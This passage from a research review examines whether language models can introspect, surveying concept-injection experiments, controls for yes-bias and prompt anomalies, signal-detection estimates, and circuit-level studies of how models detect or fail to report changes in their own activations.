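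An outsider could also learn these preferences by watching enough of the models' choices, which is how the researchers estimated the weights. The models therefore have an advantage over someone who sees only the questions and the reports, but not over someone who can test the models repeatedly.

### Labels taken from activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) asked models about their activations more directly. The models read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". The researchers calculated a score for each sentence from the model's activations and sorted the sentences into two groups by score. They showed the model sentences labelled with their groups and asked it to label new ones. Models did much better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that the models could monitor their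 own activations.

Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this without such monitoring. In one version, the researchers chose the score because it separated ethical from unethical actions. The sentences in one group therefore described bad behaviour, and a model could sort new sentences by that difference, as a person could.

To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before calculating the score. The new score still came from the model's activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious about the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it could have achieved by always choosing the larger group. The original study had also tested a score that used no ethical labels and was based on the main way the activations varied. For that score, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the model's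 first layer processes them. Given the same number of examples, the classifier did as well as the model or better.

They found something similar in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicted what a model had learned in training. A prompt might state, for example, that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" each showed up in the model's activations, sorted the results for each into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

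| Model and answer | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from about 450 examples, while the models were given only 30. But the classifiers had no information indicating that the prompt contained a false statement. Singh and colleagues suspect that they relied on simple clues, such as how common a name is. A model could have used the same clues, whatever they were, so its accuracy is not evidence that it consulted its activations.

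These controls do not show that models cannot consult them. The shuffled labels may have picked out a pattern that is useless to the model or hard to learn from a few hundred examples. Singh and colleagues got similar results with a model that could take in more examples, but they claim only that the original tests did not require privileged access.

Researchers have also trained models to answer questions about activations, and found that a model explains its own activations better than another model can. Singh and colleagues find this unsurprising, because each model's layers already work with activations in that model's own format, while another model has to learn to translate them. A model could therefore have this advantage without any special ability to introspect.

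### Observers who can read activations

Some observers can read a model's activations in addition to its words. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave an open model nine numbered sentences and altered its activations while it processed one of them. They asked the model which sentence it was, and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the released version, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

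The classifier had an advantage over the model because it had learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no labelled examples. But the researchers had chosen a setting in which the released model did especially well. The words of the nine sentences gave no clue to which one the researchers had altered, so an observer who saw only the text could not have beaten chance, 11.1%. The released model did far better than that, but somewhat worse than the classifier, which could read its activations.

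## Can a language model detect a change in its own activations?

Researchers can also test a language model's self-reports by putting a known state into the model and checking whether it reports that state. Rubin and colleagues did this when they altered one of nine sentences, building on a method that Lindsey calls concept injection.

### Adding a concept to a running model

Lindsey's main experiment works roughly as follows:

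1. Ask a Claude model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations in one layer just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words, average the results, and subtract the average from the activations for bread. What all the requests have in common cancels out, and the difference stands roughly for bread.
3. Start a new conversation. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
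4. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the difference for bread to its activations in the same layer.
5. Repeat this with other words, and compare the answers with those from trials in which nothing was added.

Suppose a layer had only three activations (real layers have thousands). If they are 2, 1 and 4 for bread and average 1, 1 and 5 for the other words, the difference is 1, 0 and −1. At an injection strength of 2, the researcher adds 2, 0 and −2 to the activations the model computes for that layer. The text given to the model is the same either way, so someone who read only that text could not tell which trials had an injection.

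The model usually reports nothing if the injection is too weak, and the concept dominates its answer if the injection is too strong. With a strong injection of "dust", for example, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" as if it could see one.

### Four criteria for introspection

On Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria.

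| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails | How the experiment tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model claims to know something it does not know | The researcher knows which concept she added |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state did | "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training | She compares trials with and without an injection |
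| Internality | The model does not learn of the state by reading its own output | A model infers that it is obsessed with bread from what it has just written | She counts only answers that report an injection before naming the concept |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before it says so | An injection makes "love" the likeliest word to follow "I am thinking about" | She asks a yes-or-no question, which is only an indirect test |

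The last criterion is the most demanding, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown that any model meets it. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", so it may name the concept correctly without recognising anything about itself. But "bread" has no obvious connection with "yes". If the model reports an injected thought only when there is one, something in it must have responded to the presence of the injection. The yes-or-no answer is therefore better evidence of introspection than the name that follows it.

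### How often Claude succeeded

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

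Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also failed in odd ways, as when it denied detecting a thought after an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm. When it succeeded, it often gave details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". Lindsey warns that the model may invent such details.

A success rate of 20% could mean that the model can hardly tell an injection from an ordinary state, or that it can tell fairly well but is reluctant to say so. The measures d′ and c, for sensitivity and caution, separate these possibilities for a person looking at a faint pattern, and they can be applied here. The calculation does not work with a false-alarm rate of exactly zero, so suppose that the true rate is 1%:

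d′ = z(0.20) − z(0.01) ≈ −0.84 + 2.33 ≈ 1.5

c = −½ [z(0.20) + z(0.01)] ≈ −½ (−0.84 − 2.33) ≈ 1.6

On these figures, the model has moderate sensitivity and is extremely cautious about reporting an injection. With the same sensitivity and no bias toward either answer, it would report about 77% of injections but raise a false alarm on 23% of untouched trials. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%, which would make d′ about 1.0, or as low as 0.1%, which would make it about 2.2. The 20% figure also excludes trials in which the model detected something but named the wrong concept, so it probably understates how often the model detected an injection.

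The newest model in these experiments was Opus 4.1, so the figures may not hold for later Claude models. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, but among the others, more capable models did not consistently do better.

### Words put in the model's mouth

In another experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and then wrote the model's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into its activations while it was processing the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant the word. Sometimes it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

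People who defended choosing a photograph they had rejected could have built their explanations from the photograph in front of them. But the model's answer changed although the conversation was the same, so it must have depended on the earlier activations. Injecting "bread" only after the forced answer did not have this effect, and an injection that matched the forced word reduced apologies more than an unrelated one did. Lindsey concludes that the model checks its answer against the answer it had been about to give. The check may be simple, such as a measure of how likely the word was given the earlier activations. The check worked best at a layer only slightly more than halfway through the model, so it is probably separate from whatever detects injected thoughts.

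Models could also distinguish an injected word from the text they were given. When "bread" was injected during an unrelated sentence, they could often report "bread" as the word they were thinking about and still copy the sentence exactly. This makes it less likely that an injection simply causes a model to hallucinate the word in its input.

### Does an injection just make models say yes?

Lindsey tested whether injections make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to any question. He asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and injections did not make it say yes more often. He also changed the main question so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected anything, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

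Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found the opposite in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model at first seemed to detect injections with up to 97.3% accuracy. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the setting with the best apparent detection, the injection raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on questions about injected thoughts and by 3.22 on the unrelated questions. The two increases were almost the same in all 40 settings, so the injection had made the model more inclined to say yes to any question.

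The same model did much better on questions where a general tendency to say "yes" would not help. It could tell which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy (chance is 10%), and which of two sentences contained the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy (chance is 50%). These are the best results from many settings, and the model did no better than chance when the injection was made in later layers. Still, the results show that the model could use information about the injection that was not in the text.

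Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with stranger questions. They asked Qwen whether another model had received an injected thought, whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. With injections at many layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At one of the better layers, it still claimed to feel hands 29% of the time and said yes about the cow 16.3% of the time. But at those layers it said yes more often when asked about a thought injected into itself. The tendency to say yes explains some of the apparent detections in Qwen, but probably not all.

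### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models named the right concept far less often, in at most 13.9% of answers for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

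Qwen said "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong guesses. Llama also guessed "apple" more than any other word, and both models tended towards common, pleasant, concrete words. If a model had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "fish" when "sushi" was injected. The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this account, they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to say it.

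To separate detection from naming, the researchers put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection rose too, but by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer, and there were still no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people explaining their choices by guessing. The comparison fits the "apple" answers well, but Nisbett and Wilson did not say that people detect a disturbance before they start guessing.

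Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence in *Latent Introspection* that models carry information about the injected concept. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the concept from a list of nine. With one prompt, the activations in a late layer indicated the right answer almost every time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection could make a concept more likely without the model having recognised it. This seems right, so even frequent correct naming is weak evidence of introspection.

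### Signals that do not reach the answer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also changed the timing. They injected the concept only while the model processed the first part of a fixed conversation, and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. Since the injection had ended and the model had written nothing under its influence, the model could answer correctly only by using stored results of its earlier processing.

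The model at first seemed to fail, giving "yes" an average probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a summary of Lindsey's results and a text explaining how a model might have access to its earlier activations. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. These are probabilities for the next word, not shares of actual answers, but they show that the earlier failure did not mean the information was missing. When the researchers read the later layers as though they were the final output, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

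It is less clear that the model used the explanation to understand its situation. The model did about as well when told, falsely, that the researchers had changed its permanent settings. It was most accurate, at 84%, when asked a vague question after meaningless filler text. With Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and with some prompts they shifted these answers more than those about injection.

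### Why models usually say no

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, studied how an injection leads to an answer in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no". The gates are most active without an injection. An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers, and these make the gates less active. If the gates' activity falls far enough, the model can answer "yes".

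To test this account, they set the 200 leading gates to the values they would have had without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The evidence carriers are harder to isolate because there are hundreds of thousands of them and no small group is essential. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others to surprise or a change of topic.

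The default "no" appears to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported detecting an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish copies from each stage of training, false alarms fell almost to zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. However, Rubin and colleagues found that even before any assistant training, OLMo could identify *which* sentence they had altered, so at least one way of reporting an injection does not require that training.

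Developers also train assistants to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations responsible for refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates give a d′ of about 1.8. If the true original false-alarm rate was 0.1%, d′ was already about 1.9, and the change only made the model report changes more readily. If it was 1%, d′ was about 1.1, so the model also became more sensitive. We can't tell from the published rates which of these happened.

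### Training models to detect injections

In the same study, the researchers trained a single added pattern of activations and left the rest of Gemma unchanged. On 100 concepts not used in training, the pattern raised detection by 74.7 percentage points without any false alarms. They think the pattern mainly makes the model more assertive about what it already detects.

Fine-tuning the model itself also improves detection. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept 71.2% of the time with no false alarms. Llama 3 8B's detection rate reached only 43.3%.

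The ability the models learned was fairly specific. The researchers made further injections by other methods, all of the same size. A trained model detected these well when their pattern resembled those in its training, but almost never otherwise. It also did not respond to most random patterns. This is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning gave the models a general ability to examine their activations.

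Detecting an injection did not help the trained models resist it, either. In tests where an injection pushed them towards a wrong answer, they gave that answer more often than before training, partly because the untrained models tended to produce nonsense instead. Training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13%.

### When only the prompt is unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that reacted to anything unusual would succeed without being specifically sensitive to changes in its activations. To distinguish a reaction to anything unusual from that specific sensitivity, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt. For example, they told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and that everything it wanted to say related to sushi.

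Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the original test, reporting many injections and raising few false alarms. But they also often called the sushi prompt an injected thought. That mistake is understandable if the only other answer is that nothing happened, since the prompt did try to make the model think about sushi. So the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test but failed the three-option test.

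These results are strong evidence that the models cannot tell an injection from an odd instruction, but they do not show that the models are insensitive to their own states. A woman may know that her heart is racing without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it, and the sushi prompt may well have put a model into an unusual state. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, and that injection tests require access to something an observer who sees only the input lacks. They conclude that passing the original test doesn't show that a model represents its states as its own. They could not try the new condition on Claude Opus 4.1, because only Anthropic can change its activations, and it might do better than the open models did.

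### How a model reports the position of an injection

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues designed a test to meet several of these objections. They show a model ten short pieces of text and inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label of that piece or with "none", so a general push towards "yes" would not help. They look only at the first word it chooses, so it cannot get any information from its own answer.

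The researchers tested small models from three families. On average, Qwen found the altered piece 54% of the time, Llama 44% and Gemma 66%, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The models correctly answered "none" on 89%, 63% and 88% of untouched trials, respectively. Results varied widely around these averages. With one way of labelling the pieces, Llama claimed to find an alteration in most of the untouched trials. For each model, the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials, so the scores would probably be lower for concepts picked at random.

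The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. Thirty-two heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any alteration, and one or two in a later layer affected which position it named. When the researchers set the middle-layer heads to their values from an injection at one position and the later heads to their values from an injection at another, the model usually named the position that matched the later heads. When they restored the middle-layer heads to their values without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried information about the position.

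Zou and colleagues think detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. They say a model introspects if an internal change causes its report, the report does not depend on the model reading its own output, and the report is not just a direct translation of the change into words. They also replaced one of the ten pieces with the name of the concept, without an injection, and the models rarely picked it out. This is some evidence that the models were not just choosing whatever stood out in the text, though a single word may stand out much less than an instruction to be obsessed with sushi.

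The November study by Rubin and colleagues gives a reason for caution about such results. In an untrained network with random settings, a simple classifier could use activations recorded later in the text to identify which sentence had been altered. Its accuracy was 31.5% just after the list of sentences and 21.5% after another 256 pieces of text, compared with about 11% without an injection. An injection therefore leaves traces simply because of how these networks pass information along, and a trained model might learn to detect them without being able to report anything else about its own processing.

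Whether a model can locate an injection also depends on the injection's strength and layer. Zou and colleagues found that their models could not locate random patterns of the same size as the concepts. But in Rubin and colleagues' main test, random patterns made up half of the injections, each four times as large as a typical activation, and the model located most of them. At the same strength but a slightly later layer, it located only 37.7%.

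### States that models do not report

A state can affect a model's behaviour without showing up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) described experiments with injected "pain states", a label that does not imply that the model felt anything. These states changed the model's behaviour, and a classifier could detect them at the point where the model forms its answer. With training, the model could name them without error. Without such training, the pain states produced no more reports than similar control injections did with any of the ways of asking tested, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. This contrasts with the studies of location, because the model did not report information that was present.

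To interpret a negative result like this, we need to know how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If a model doesn't report an injection in any of ten trials, its true detection rate could be as high as 26%. If it doesn't report one in any of a thousand trials, the rate is probably below 0.3%. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, therefore recommends stating an upper limit on the effect instead of only reporting no significant difference.

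Models may also be able to put only some kinds of state into words. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied which representations a model can express. Macar and colleagues found that, in Gemma, concepts whose patterns pushed the model more strongly towards saying their names tended to resemble the ones it detected. When a model fails to report a state, the reason may therefore be how it represents that state rather than a complete lack of introspection.

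### What would show a second-order representation?

A language model always uses its own activations, so using them is not enough to show that it can detect a change in them. Singh and colleagues compare this with ordinary computer programs, which use the values stored in memory. Some programs can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as their type, and act on the descriptions. The question is whether a language model does something similar with its activations.

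Accurate reports cannot show whether a language model detects changes in its own activations. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed some limit. If injections always push them past that limit, the program will report every injection correctly, but it checks only the size of its activations, not whether something altered them. The same could be true of a language model, even if it explained its answer fluently.

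Singh and colleagues suggest testing how far the ability extends. A representation that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The detectors that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained fail this test because they missed injections that differed from those in training. The circuit in Gemma does somewhat better, since different concepts activate different evidence carriers but affect the same gates. The evidence would be stronger if the gates responded the same way to disturbances other than injected concepts.

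The model should also use the information for something besides answering the researcher's question. If an injection disturbs a calculation, for example, the model might lower its confidence in the answer or check it again. The experiment with forced words comes closest to this, because whether the model accepted a forced word as its own depended on its earlier activations. However, a simple comparison between the word and the earlier prediction could produce the same behaviour without representing the prediction as the model's intention.

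Finally, researchers need to separate the state that a model is supposed to represent from the signs that usually go with it. If they suspect that the model reacts only to large activations, they can make some activations large without injecting a concept, and inject concepts without changing the size of the activations. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which models accurately reported an internal signal by relying on other information that went with it. The models relied on that information less after training in which the researchers changed the signal directly.
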